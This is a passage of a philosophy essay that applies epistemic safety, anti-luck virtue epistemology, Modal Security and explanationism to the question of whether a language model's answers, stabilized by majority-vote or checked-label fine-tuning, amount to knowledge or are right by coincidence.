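Suppose the random draw went well, and the model now gives the right answer in every wording. Whether it could easily have been wrong depends on what counts as the method. If the method is this trained model answering this question, only the wording can vary, and the answer is safe. If the method is this trained model answering similar questions, its fixed errors on those questions count too, and it gets about 40 of the 100 wrong. If the method is the whole training run, including the random draw, two runs in five would have left the model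 with the wrong answer to this question.

The last two descriptions lead to the same verdict here only because of the numbers chosen. The table shows how often the model would be wrong under each description in four cases where it answers the original question correctly.

| How the researcher chose the labels | Other wordings of this question | Similar questions | Repeated training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
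| One sample; similar questions also start at 60% | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| One sample; the model was already right on all similar questions | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Majority of 101 samples; similar questions start at 40% | 0% | 98% | 2% |
| Correct answers that someone has checked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Rewording a question can't show whether the answer was checked or is right by luck. In the two middle rows of the table, answers that count as safe across similar questions count as unsafe across repeated runs, or the reverse, so the verdict depends on which of these the safety condition covers.

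### How finely to describe a method

Philosophers call this the generality problem. One can describe the process behind a belief broadly or in detail, so every belief comes from many methods at once. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts vision in general with vision of large objects at close range in good light. Zhao explains in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* that under a detailed description so few errors count that beliefs that are true by luck may pass as safe, while under a broad one so many count that people would know very little.

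Williamson acknowledges the problem and prefers very detailed descriptions of methods, which can include facts that the believer can't detect. Someone who looks at a pencil on a desk and walks slowly backward will eventually see only a blur, and may make mistakes about it. If looking at the pencil were a single method at every distance, those mistakes would mean that the person did not know what they saw from close up. So Williamson treats small changes in the surroundings as changes of method.

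On his approach, a model trained on the right label arguably uses a different method from one trained on the wrong label, since their parameters differ. The second model's mistakes would then not count against the first. But the same reasoning might extend to the wording of the question. With random sampling switched off, a model with fixed parameters always gives the same answer to the same wording. If changing the wording also changed the method, every right answer would be safe, including Qwen2.5-3B's answer "Greek", which changed when the question was reworded.

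Williamson offers no rule for stopping. He thinks that in some cases one must first judge whether a person knows something, and only then decide which errors were close enough to matter. That may be reasonable for people, since most of us agree about who knows what in ordinary cases. But few people have firm intuitions about what a fine-tuned language model knows, so the approach helps little here.

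How the source is described also affects Pritchard's argument that generative AI is unsafe. He treats generative AI as one source, whose fabrications count against everything it produces. He describes newspapers more narrowly, as sources of lottery results, so the horoscope in the same newspaper presumably doesn't count against them. A defender of AI could describe it just as narrowly, as GPT-4 on the birth dates of very famous people. Pritchard might reply that users can't tell which questions fall within such a narrow source, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he doesn't require people to be able to tell which method they are using.

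### Why errors on other questions count

The idea that other propositions matter arose because nobody can falsely believe a necessary truth, such as a truth of mathematics. In Pritchard's example, a man called Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a calculator and correctly believes that the answer is 156. Unknown to him, the calculator is broken and displays random numbers. He does not know the product, yet his belief meets Sosa's version of the safety condition.

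The loophole extends beyond arithmetic. Blome-Tillmann's *Sensitivity Actually* describes Hannah, who sees Federer win a tennis final on television. The broadcaster is showing last year's match, but Federer has just won again. Suppose she now believes that either Federer has just won or 4657 is prime, with no idea whether 4657 is prime. It is prime, so her belief is true in every possible world, even though she holds it only because of the old match. Blome-Tillmann uses the example against the sensitivity condition, but it works equally well against Sosa's formula, because anyone could make a lucky belief "safe" by attaching a necessary truth to it with "or".

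Counting false beliefs in other propositions closes the loophole, since Mathema could easily have believed that 12 × 13 = 157. Zhao describes how philosophers differ on which beliefs to count. Pritchard counts any belief that the person forms on the same basis in a nearby world. Williamson counts beliefs in nearby propositions, formed on a similar basis. Jaakko Hirvelä counts only answers to the same inquiry, such as "What is 12 times 13?", reached by the same intellectually virtuous method.

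All three deny that Mathema's belief is safe, but they can disagree if the calculator becomes consistent. Suppose it still produces a random number the first time anyone enters a given multiplication, then stores that number and displays it every time afterward. By chance it has stored 156 for 12 × 13. If only answers to that question count, and the method is to use the calculator as it now is, Mathema could not easily have been wrong. (Hirvelä could still object that relying on such a machine isn't virtuous.) But if entering 12 × 14 counts as using the same method, his belief is unsafe, since the answer stored for 12 × 14 is almost certainly wrong.

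This calculator treats multiplications the way the researcher in the example treated questions. It seems as clear as before that Mathema doesn't know the product, and this is a strong reason to reject the description on which only rewordings count.

### Which questions are similar

A language model answers questions on almost every subject, so anyone judging whether one answer is safe has to decide which other answers count. One of Williamson's formulas sets no limit on subject matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Pat, who draws cards from a hat and believes whatever is written on them. She comes to believe from the first card that oranges are fruits, and from the second that America is a province of Australia. Pat doesn't know that oranges are fruits, because the same method could easily have led her to a false belief about something else. By that standard, a model's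 answer about Steve Jobs could be unsafe because the model fabricated a single court case.

Narrower sets of questions give different error rates. Suppose that training has left a model with stable answers about birth dates, and that these are right for all of 100 famous people and for 60 of 100 obscure ones. One of those 60 is a chemist about whom the model also answers every other question correctly. The model is then wrong on 20 percent of all the birth dates, 40 percent of the obscure people's birth dates, and none of the questions about the chemist. Researchers already use different sets. Jacomy and Borra asked for the birth dates of many people, while Xu and colleagues tested facts related to the original question.

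Philosophers have tried to settle the matter with examples. In one by Sven Bernecker, Mia asks a customer in a soccer bar how a match ended, and he tells her it was a tie. The customers are reliable about who won but often wrong about scores. Mia seems to know that the match was a tie, even though the customer could easily have told her a wrong score instead. A model that is reliable about the year of a person's birth but not the day would be similar. A defender of global safety can answer that being told of a tie is a different basis from being told a score, or that two propositions are close only if they answer the same question. Zhao thinks such exchanges may not settle the matter, because each side can adjust what counts as the same basis or a close proposition to suit its own verdict.

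Zhao therefore looks for two cases where no choice of boundary gets both right. In the first, which comes from José Zalabardo, Roger believes that the British intelligence service MI6 does not keep living brains in vats and feed them false experiences. His friend Novak, who works there, told him so. Novak thinks MI6 does keep such brains, and he lied to protect the secret. But he is mistaken about the brains, so what he told Roger is true. Novak is reliable on every other topic.

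Roger's belief is true by luck, since Novak's mistake happens to cancel his lie. But it is hard to find a falsehood Roger could easily have believed on Novak's word. Brains like that are technically impossible, so Novak's statement could not easily have been false, and he is right about everything else except his own state of mind. If Roger had asked, Novak would have claimed to believe what he said. To call Roger's belief unsafe, a philosopher has to count this possible error about Novak.

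The other case adapts an example by Jennifer Lackey. Stella, a devout creationist, teaches her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She prepared the lesson from reliable books because she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence supports. The pupils appear to know what she taught them. But in Zhao's version, the school also requires Stella to say that she believes her lessons, so the pupils could easily have formed a false belief about what she believes. If that kind of error makes Roger's belief unsafe, it also makes the pupils' belief about human evolution unsafe. If it doesn't count, Roger's lucky belief is safe.

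Zhao considers the reply that the pupils rely on the curriculum and not on what Stella believes. Zhao says one can block this reply by supposing that the parents told the pupils to believe Stella because she knows everything she teaches. But then the pupils' belief rests on a false assumption about Stella, so it is less obvious that they know.

A philosopher can also accept that Roger's belief is safe but deny that he knows for some other reason, since Pritchard and others treat safety as only one requirement for knowledge. Safety would then no longer exclude every kind of luck that knowledge excludes, which was its main attraction. So Zhao's argument weakens the claim that global safety rules out all such luck more than it weakens the claim that safety is one of several requirements for knowledge.

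Zhao allows that someone may find a principled boundary. Until then, a researcher who calls a trained answer "safe" based on similar questions should say which questions they used, and preferably try more than one set.

### Chances that are already past

Treating the training run as the method means counting events from before anyone asked the question. Philosophers disagree about whether such events can make a belief unsafe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe someone who pours and drinks a glass of pure water while standing next to a person who has just won a lottery. If that person had lost, they would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass. Neta and Rohrbaugh think the drinker knows the water is pure. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, disagrees, because the drinker could so easily have had the same experience with poisoned water. He grants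 that the intuition that the drinker doesn't know is weak when nothing has actually gone wrong, and that the drinker's success is a real achievement.

*Safety*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, distinguishes between past events that were settled and those that were left to chance. In a case by Juan Comesaña that it discusses, Judy stands at a crossroads and directs guests to a party down the left road. The host wants to avoid Michael, so if Judy sees him, she will give him the same directions and then phone the host, who will move the party. One guest considers coming disguised as Michael, decides against it, and gets correct directions. According to the chapter, this guest knows where the party is because the decision had ruled out the disguise, but would not know if the guest had decided by flipping a coin.

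By this standard, a looked-up label resembles the decision, and a label from one random sample resembles the coin flip. A label chosen by majority vote falls in between. When five samples from the 60 percent model produce a correct majority, the split is three to two about half the time, so one different sample would have reversed the label. With 101 samples, only about one in 80 correct majorities has a one-vote margin. This matters on Pritchard's view, where luck depends on how little would have had to change for the label to be wrong.

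The chapter also mentions Tomas Bogardus's view that cases like the party go wrong by placing the risk before the person forms the belief. On that view, if a model forms its answer afresh each time someone asks, the random draw wouldn't count, because it happened earlier, during training. But this kind of training seems to be where the answer was formed. Suppose a woman flips a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40, and the coin lands on the first, which is true. The next day she remembers it and would give the same answer however anyone asked. She still doesn't know it, because remembering a guess doesn't turn it into knowledge. A model that repeats one sampled answer is in much the same position.

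### Lucky schooling

Luck in training does not always undermine an answer. Suppose a city assigns children to schools by lottery, and one school teaches chemistry well while the other teaches nonsense. A girl who wins a place at the good school could easily have grown up with false beliefs about chemistry, but she still knows that water contains hydrogen. People owe many of their abilities to this kind of luck. Similarly, a model's right answers might count as knowledge despite the random choices in its training.

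Two examples in Pritchard (2013), *There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge*, support this defense. In the first, a woman escapes a sniper's bullet because she happens to glance down, and she sees that her socks don't match. She is lucky to be alive, and so lucky to know anything, but she still knows that her socks don't match. In the second, someone happens to walk past an office in time to overhear a truthful colleague on the phone. She is lucky to have the evidence, but it still gives her knowledge.

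In his 2015 article, Pritchard explains that such luck is harmless because what matters is the risk of error given the basis a person actually has, however lucky they were to get it. His examples concern luck in being able to know and luck in having evidence. Luck in acquiring an ability seems to belong with them, because someone who now has a dependable ability is unlikely to go wrong when using it.

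The defense therefore works if the training gave the model an ability. Two imaginary training procedures show what that requires. Both fix one answer for each question, with a 60 percent chance that it is the right one. In ballot training, a single random draw settles the whole run, so 60 percent of runs produce a model that is right about everything and the rest produce one that is wrong about everything. In coin-flip training, each question has its own random draw.

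For a single question, the two procedures look the same. They differ in what a right answer to one question implies about the next. Let $p$ be the chance of being right on each question, and let $\rho$ be the correlation, across repeated runs, between being right on one question and being right on another. Then

$$P(\text{right on the second} \mid \text{right on the first}) = p + \rho\,(1-p).$$

In ballot training $\rho$ is 1, so a model that gets one question right gets the next right too. In coin-flip training $\rho$ is 0, so the chance of getting the next question right stays at 60 percent. The successful model from ballot training is like the girl at the good school, while the successful model from coin-flip training is more like a child who guessed every answer in a chemistry exam and then memorized the guesses.

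The right answers from both procedures are safe if only rewordings count, and none of them are safe if repeated runs count. Similar questions distinguish the two procedures, which is a good reason to include them even though they are hard to choose.

Real training probably lies between these extremes. Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned from varied biographies how to get from a name to the facts about that person, and this helped with people who had only one biography. That looks like an ability, whereas training a model to always give its majority answer to unrelated questions about birth dates would be much closer to flipping coins.

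Researchers could estimate $\rho$ by training several copies of a model with different random seeds and recording which questions each copy gets right. Across Khanbayov and Kurban's three runs on the same charts, the fall in majority accuracy on the 100 held-out questions had a standard deviation of 8.4 points. If the seed had affected each question independently, it would have been at most about 5. This suggests that random choices in training helped or harmed many answers together, though three runs are too few to be sure.

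### What a teacher has that a vote may lack

One objection to the comparison with schooling is that a teacher knows the subject and passes that knowledge on, whereas a vote among a model's own answers involves nobody who knows the subject. Stella is a counterexample to the simplest form of this objection. She doesn't believe that humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, so she doesn't know it, yet her pupils learn it from her. Pritchard, who discusses Stella in his article on AI, thinks her pupils would feel betrayed if they found out that she doesn't believe it, but that they can and should rely on what she tells them. Goldberg (2007), in *How lucky can you get?*, likewise argues that testimony can generate knowledge.

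The objector could still claim that someone earlier in the chain must know. Zhao points out that this is true of Stella's lesson, which came from reliable sources. But it may also be true of a model, since its tendency to give the right answer presumably comes from text, much of it written by people who knew their subject. If the model has absorbed the answer and some wordings of the question only interfere with retrieving it, a vote over many wordings could recover what those people knew.

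A better objection is that Stella chooses her lesson because the evidence supports it, whereas a majority vote selects the answer the model gives most often. Suppose the model answers 90 questions correctly 60 percent of the time and 10 others correctly 40 percent of the time, and that its wrong answer to a given question is always the same. Training it on the majority answer from 101 samples per question would raise its average accuracy from 58 to about 88 percent, but it would then consistently give the wrong answer to nearly all of the 10 questions.

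A source like this is far better than the guru in another of Blome-Tillmann's examples. Will believes that 4657 is prime because a wildly unreliable guru told him so, but the guru could just as easily have said the same of 4659, which is divisible by 3. A single sample from the 60 percent model is not much better than the guru. The large vote is much better, but it is still wrong on about one question in eight, and no one can tell which ones from the votes. To treat its right answers as safe, someone would need a principled way to separate the 90 questions from the 10, for instance by showing that on the 90 the model gives the answer because it is true.

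## Whether a stable true answer can still be right by coincidence

Some philosophers think that knowing something means believing it because it is true, and that safety is at best a sign of this. Others keep the safety condition but add a second requirement. Both groups rely on cases where a belief could not easily have been false but still seems to be right by coincidence. If such cases are possible, a model could answer a question correctly however it is worded, and answer similar questions correctly too, without knowing the answers.

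### A thermometer with a hidden helper

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, describes a man called Temp who checks a room's temperature with a thermometer. He has no reason to distrust it, but it is broken, and its reading fluctuates at random within a certain range. Whenever he looks at it, someone hidden in the room adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. If the thermometer had shown 23 degrees instead of 19, the room would have been at 23.

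As long as the helper stays at work, Temp could not easily form a false belief about the temperature, whatever the thermometer shows. His beliefs therefore meet even global safety. Pritchard still denies that Temp knows the temperature. The helper makes the room match the thermometer, whereas a working thermometer would respond to the room, so Temp's success does not come from an ability to find out how warm it is.

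Pritchard concludes that two separate intuitions guide our judgments about knowledge, one that it excludes luck and the other that it comes from ability. According to Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard still thought in 2005 that a safety condition was enough on its own, but from 2007 he gave an ability condition equal weight. His ability condition is fairly weak. The person's ability has to help them reach a true belief but need not be the main reason they do, which leaves room for learning things from other people.

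Christoph Kelp argues that Temp should count as knowing under a condition this weak. Temp does use an ability, since he would go wrong if he misread the dial. Pritchard added the condition to ensure that beliefs fit the facts and not the other way around, but Broncano-Berrocal (2014), in *Anti-Luck (Too Weak) Virtue Epistemology*, also thinks it is too weak to do this. The Temp case is therefore better evidence that safety isn't enough for knowledge than that Pritchard has found what is missing.

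Training has no close counterpart to the helper, who changes the facts to fit the thermometer, because training a model on checked answers changes the model to fit the facts. Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer comes nearest, since the standard of success then changes with the model's answers, although the facts stay the same.

### Buried treasure

Pritchard's safety condition is part of a wider account of luck, which counts an event as lucky if it happens but fails to happen in many of the nearest possible worlds. Jennifer Lackey's 2008 paper "What Luck Is Not" attacks this account with an example. Sophie wants to bury her treasure in the northwest corner of an island, in soil where roses will grow. Only one patch there is suitable, and she is good enough at judging soil to find it. A month later Vincent, who knows nothing about the treasure, comes to the same corner to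 plant a rose bush in memory of his mother. He is also good at judging soil, so he digs in the same patch and finds the treasure.

In Lackey's example, neither Vincent nor the person who buried the treasure could easily have picked another spot, so Vincent finds it in nearly all the nearby worlds. His discovery still seems obviously lucky. Levy, in *What, and where, luck is*, replies that Lackey looks for the luck in the wrong place, because it came before the discovery, which was itself only fortunate. Stoutenburg, in *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck*, argues that this reply fails. *An account of luck, fortune and fate* (2026) bases luck on whether an event results from skill, and uses this to distinguish accidental discoveries of treasure from others. On such a view, Vincent is presumably lucky because his skill is in finding good soil, not treasure.

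Sophie had her reasons for burying the treasure where she did, and Vincent had his for digging there, but neither acted because of the other. Whatever we call Vincent's discovery, a trained answer can be right in the same way. A model may have a firm tendency to give a certain date for reasons that have nothing to do with that date being right.

### Evidence that undermines a belief

If a user discovers that a model's answer arose in this way, the discovery may undermine their belief in the answer by showing that the belief had a poor basis, even though it isn't evidence that the answer is false. In *Modal Security*, Clarke-Doane and Baras (2019) defend the principle of the same name, that evidence undermines a belief only if it gives a reason to doubt that the belief is safe or that it is sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false.

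Simple cases fit the principle. If you learn that your belief came from a pill that unpredictably makes people believe either a claim or its denial, you have reason to think you could easily have believed the opposite.

Modal Security also has large consequences in ethics. Some philosophers argue that we can use evolution to explain our moral beliefs without assuming that any of them are true, and that learning this undermines them. Clarke-Doane and Baras reply that the evolutionary explanation gives us no reason to think that either basic moral truths or our moral beliefs could easily have been different. If the principle is right, the explanation alone doesn't undermine the beliefs.

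A harder case for them is Jan, who uses a computer to find out which numbers are prime. He learns that the machine was stuck for the last ten numbers and would have called any number prime. As it happens, all ten were prime. They could not have been anything else, and a stuck machine could not easily have given another answer, yet Jan should clearly stop relying on what it told him. Clarke-Doane and Baras agree, and they can explain why. Their version of safety also counts false beliefs about similar propositions, and Jan could easily have typed in a number that wasn't prime. (The MedGemma model that answered "Yes" about every X-ray was stuck in much the same way.)

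### Coincidences that could not have gone otherwise

A convincing counterexample must leave no possibility of error in similar situations. Faraci (2019) constructs one in *Groundwork for an Explanationist Account of Epistemic Coincidence*. Eula has good reason to trust something called the Source to list prime numbers, but it produces numbers at random, and all of them happen to be prime. Faraci stipulates that in every possible world Eula consults the Source and gets the same numbers from it. Another woman, Lisa, divides each number by its possible factors, and she too gets the same results in every possible world. Neither woman could have been wrong, but it seems that only Eula is right by coincidence.

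Faraci thinks the difference lies in what explains their beliefs. Two friends meet by coincidence if one is in Minsk on sabbatical and the other is there on vacation. It is less of a coincidence if one followed the other, or if both came for the same conference. By analogy, a true belief is right by coincidence if the fact doesn't explain the belief, the belief doesn't explain the fact, and nothing else explains both. Temp doesn't meet this description, because the thermometer's reading explains both his belief and, through the helper, the room's temperature. Faraci presents the description as one way for a belief to be coincidental, so Temp could still be lucky for some other reason.

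Clarke-Doane and Baras discuss a similar case, in which Aya learns that her computer has been using a random number generator. They doubt that the story makes sense, since a device that gives the same primes in every possible world is hardly random. They add that trusting random number generators is generally an unsafe way to form beliefs. Finally, they argue that if the worlds where Aya goes wrong are remote, it is unclear why she should care about them, and if those worlds are close, her belief is unsafe and Modal Security explains why the news undermines it.

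The complaint that the story is incoherent is weaker than it looks because, as Faraci notes, the belief only has to be the same in possible worlds close enough to matter. The coin-flip training described earlier, which isn't his example, shows how this could happen without magic. With a 60 percent chance of being right on each question, about one run in 165 gets all ten right, since $0.6^{10}$ is about 0.006. The model from such a run then gives those ten right answers in any wording, but it doesn't seem to know them.

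The best reply for Clarke-Doane and Baras is therefore to treat the whole training run as the method, which makes the ten right answers unsafe. That verdict is right, but we choose this description of the method because we have already recognized the run as a lottery, so we don't discover the luck by applying the safety condition.

Korman and Locke (2023), in *Modal Security and Evolutionary Debunking*, object to the principle on different grounds. They accept a weak version, which says that evidence undermines a belief only if it leaves the person unjustified in thinking the belief safe and sensitive. But they argue that this version can't protect moral beliefs, because our grounds for thinking them safe are themselves moral beliefs, so anything that undermines our moral beliefs also undermines those grounds.

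A stronger version requires the evidence to give a reason to think the belief is *not* safe or *not* sensitive. Korman and Locke try to refute it with a case that Clarke-Doane and Baras devised. Abe tells Wanda that worms are insects, and Ben assures her that Abe is reliable. Then Cas, whom she has every reason to trust, tells her not to trust Ben. Wanda has lost her reason to rely on Abe, although nothing suggests that Abe is unreliable. Clarke-Doane and Baras had revised their principle to allow for such chains, but Korman and Locke argue that the revision is again too weak to protect moral beliefs.

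Users of AI can easily end up in Wanda's position. Suppose a company says that experts checked the answers in its training data, and a user finds out that the company says this about all its products, whether or not it is true. The user has no new evidence that any particular answer is wrong, but no longer has a reason to trust it.

Korman and Locke think that, even in the pill example, the belief is undermined by learning that it has no suitable explanatory connection to the truth. Pritchard, by contrast, argues in *Anti-luck virtue epistemology and epistemic defeat* (2018) that some evidence undermines a belief by showing that ability doesn't properly explain why it is safely true. Temp isn't a clear example of this. If he learns only that the thermometer is broken, he gets a misleading reason to doubt that his beliefs are safe. If he also learns about the helper, he has an excellent reason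 to go on believing the readings.

### Believing something because it is true

Tomas Bogardus and Will Perrin go further and drop the safety condition altogether. On their view, called explanationism, a person knows something if and only if they believe it because it is true. Mortini sets out this view in *The Explanationist and the Modalist* in order to criticize it. The truth of the belief must be a crucial part of the explanation of why the person holds it, meaning a part that remains after removing everything the explanation doesn't need. If someone sees a cup of coffee in front of them, the explanation of their belief that it is there can leave out the exact lighting but not the cup. Temp fails this test because the temperature doesn't explain his beliefs about it.

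Bogardus and Perrin also think people can know things without believing them safely. In their main example, Mia reads the time from the most accurate clock in the world. It is 8:20 and the clock is working, but a radioactive isotope nearby could decay at any moment, which would freeze the clock at 8:22. Mia seems to know the time, although she could easily have been wrong.

Mortini answers that we should consider only possibilities in which the surroundings are the same, which here means those where the isotope has not decayed. Mia is right in all of them. Bogardus and Perrin object that this rule makes some lucky guesses safe. They imagine someone who teleports uncontrollably from place to place, tries to name each place as it flashes past, and once guesses "Waffle House" and happens to be right. If the surroundings must stay the same, only visits to Waffle Houses count, and the guess is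 true in all of them.

Mortini's own counterexample is a clock with a manufacturing fault that makes it stop at exactly 8:22, just as Russell looks at it. The clock shows 8:22 because it is 8:22, so explanationism implies that Russell knows the time. Mortini thinks Russell can't know it, because nobody learns the time from a stopped clock. Bogardus and Perrin reply that the clock is still stopping when Russell looks. After that moment, it shows 8:22 because it *was* 8:22.

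Their reply seems right, and it has an awkward consequence for trained models, which neither side mentions. Training can keep a model's answer the same after the facts change. Suppose someone checks in March who chairs a committee and trains a model on the name. The chair leaves in June and returns in September. In October the model's answer is true again, but the model gives it because it was true in March. Although the label was checked and the answer never varied, the answer is now right by coincidence, as a stopped clock can be.

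Mortini's other objection concerns Barney, who sees the only real barn in an area full of convincing façades. Bogardus and Perrin suggest that he may believe there is a barn on the hill because he is surrounded by things that look like barns. If so, the truth plays no crucial part in his belief, and he doesn't know that there is a barn there. Mortini replies that Barney's belief that the object on the hill is a barn still depends on that object. Barney would then know that the object is a barn without knowing that there is a barn on the hill, which Mortini considers absurd. Bogardus and Perrin answer that it is unclear whether he knows either, and that if he did know the first he could deduce the second. They count the lack of a clear verdict as a strength, since philosophers disagree about the case, but it is less of a strength for anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model.

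### Three trained answers

These philosophers did not devise their tests for consistency training, so the verdicts below extend their views to new cases. Suppose three models all give 1874 as an obscure chemist's birth year, however the question is worded, and the year is correct. The models differ only in how they came to give that answer.

- *Checked:* the trainers looked up the year in a birth register and trained the model on it.
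- *Inherited:* the trainers used the model's majority answer. The model had read obituaries by people who knew the chemist, and only certain wordings threw it off.
- *Coincidental:* the trainers again used the majority answer, but the model had read nothing about the chemist's birth. It tends to give 1874 for any chemist of that period, because the year is common in its training text.

Repeating the fine-tuning would distinguish them no better than rewording the question does, because a vote over many answers would select 1874 each time, even with the third model. The chemist's date of birth is also a settled fact about the past. The coincidental answer is therefore like Vincent's discovery, because two things coincide by chance even though neither could easily have been different.

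Sensitivity does separate the third model from the first two. If the chemist had been born in 1875, the register and the obituaries would presumably have recorded that year, and the first two models would have given a different answer. The third would still have answered 1874. A user who learns how the third model arrived at its answer therefore has a reason to doubt that the answer is sensitive. Clarke-Doane and Baras can agree with their critics that learning this undermines the user's belief, so the dispute over Modal Security makes little practical difference for ordinary facts like this one.

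The table gives the likely verdict of each view.

| View | Checked | Inherited | Coincidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety across rewordings | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Safety across similar questions | Depends on the model's other answers | Depends on the model's other answers | Unsafe |
| Safety and ability | Disputable | Probably knowledge | Not knowledge |
| Explanationism | Knowledge | Probably knowledge | Not knowledge |
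| Modal Security: does learning the history undermine a user's belief? | No | Not unless wrong majorities are common | Yes |

The coincidental answer fails every test except rewording. The checked answer causes trouble for Pritchard's ability condition, because the trainers found the answer and the model would have become just as sure of a false label. The same could be said of a child whose parents tell her when her grandmother was born, except that people who learn from others usually have some ability to notice when an informant is unreliable. Fine-tuning on a label doesn't call on any such ability in the model. If the model does count as knowing, it is because understanding the question and recalling the answer are enough of a contribution.

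Trainers can also let a model produce answers at random and train it only on those that match a checked key. This resembles Faraci's variation in which a demon who loves knowledge makes Eula's beliefs stable only when they are true. Faraci thinks she would still be right by coincidence, unless she knew about the demon. The comparison is imperfect because the demon only stabilizes a belief Eula already has, while the training turns an answer the model gave occasionally into the one it always gives. The answer's truth therefore helps explain why the model gives it now.

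A user who learns that the answer began as a random sample can also keep believing it. Clarke-Doane and Baras make a similar point about someone who discovers that a mad scientist would have put their brain in a vat if a die had not landed on six. That person had a narrow escape but can still believe that they have hands.

The views differ most on the inherited answer. Suppose one in ten of the model's majority answers about chemists is wrong. The answer 1874 then resembles Barney's real barn. If all those answers count when judging safety, 1874 is unsafe, even though it comes from people who knew. Explanationists can say either that the model gives this answer because it is true or that it gives whatever is common in its training text. Bogardus and Perrin's treatment of Barney allows either.

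### Telling inheritance from coincidence

Faraci describes a natural test for an explanatory connection. To find out whether one friend followed a second to Minsk, we can ask whether both would have been in Helsinki if the second had gone there instead. Applying this test to a model would mean changing the facts in the training text and training again. Researchers could try it on a small scale with invented people like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. They could give some of these people new birth dates, retrain the model, and check whether its majority answers change to match.

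Asking the model similar questions takes less work and can be nearly as informative. Suppose a model with inherited answers is right on 90 percent of comparable questions, and a model with coincidental ones is right on 5 percent. One more right answer multiplies the odds of inheritance by 18, and two multiply them by 324 if the questions are independent. Such results only show that the model's answers to questions of this kind are usually connected to the truth, so any one answer could still be an exception.

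Mathematics needs a different approach because mathematical truths could not have been false. On the standard analysis, a belief in a mathematical truth is automatically sensitive, however the person came to hold it. Mortini, who otherwise defends safety, concedes that explanationism handles such truths better. The problem matters for consistency training because training on majority answers has had its clearest successes in mathematics.

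One way out is to reason about impossible situations. Faraci describes Leo, who believes that 89 is prime because he found it in a list headed "Some Prime Numbers". The list is actually of Fibonacci numbers, and 89 happens to be prime too. If 89 were not prime, Lisa, who checks for factors, would find another factor, but Leo's list would still include 89. *Realism, reliability, and epistemic possibility* (Topey 2021) suggests that the relevant possibilities are ways the world might be for all we know, rather than ways it could really have been. A user who hasn't worked out whether 4657 is prime can consider both possibilities and ask whether the model would answer differently in each.

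In mathematics, asking a model similar questions can largely serve the purpose that changing the facts would serve in other subjects. We can't retrain a model in a world where 4657 isn't prime, but we can ask it about 4659, which isn't. A model that works out the answer will give a different one for 4659, while a model that calls every odd number prime will not. The more of these questions a model gets right, the less likely it is to be right by coincidence. A weighted coin that gives the right answer 60 percent of the time would get 100 out of 100 only about once in $10^{22}$ attempts. Faraci agrees that luck becomes less likely as the number of questions grows, and claims only that such a run would still be a coincidence if it happened.

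That calculation is valid only if each answer is a separate draw, which may not be true when a model uses a shortcut. A model that calls a number prime whenever 2, 3 and 5 don't divide it will be right about every number from 6 to 48 but wrong about 49.
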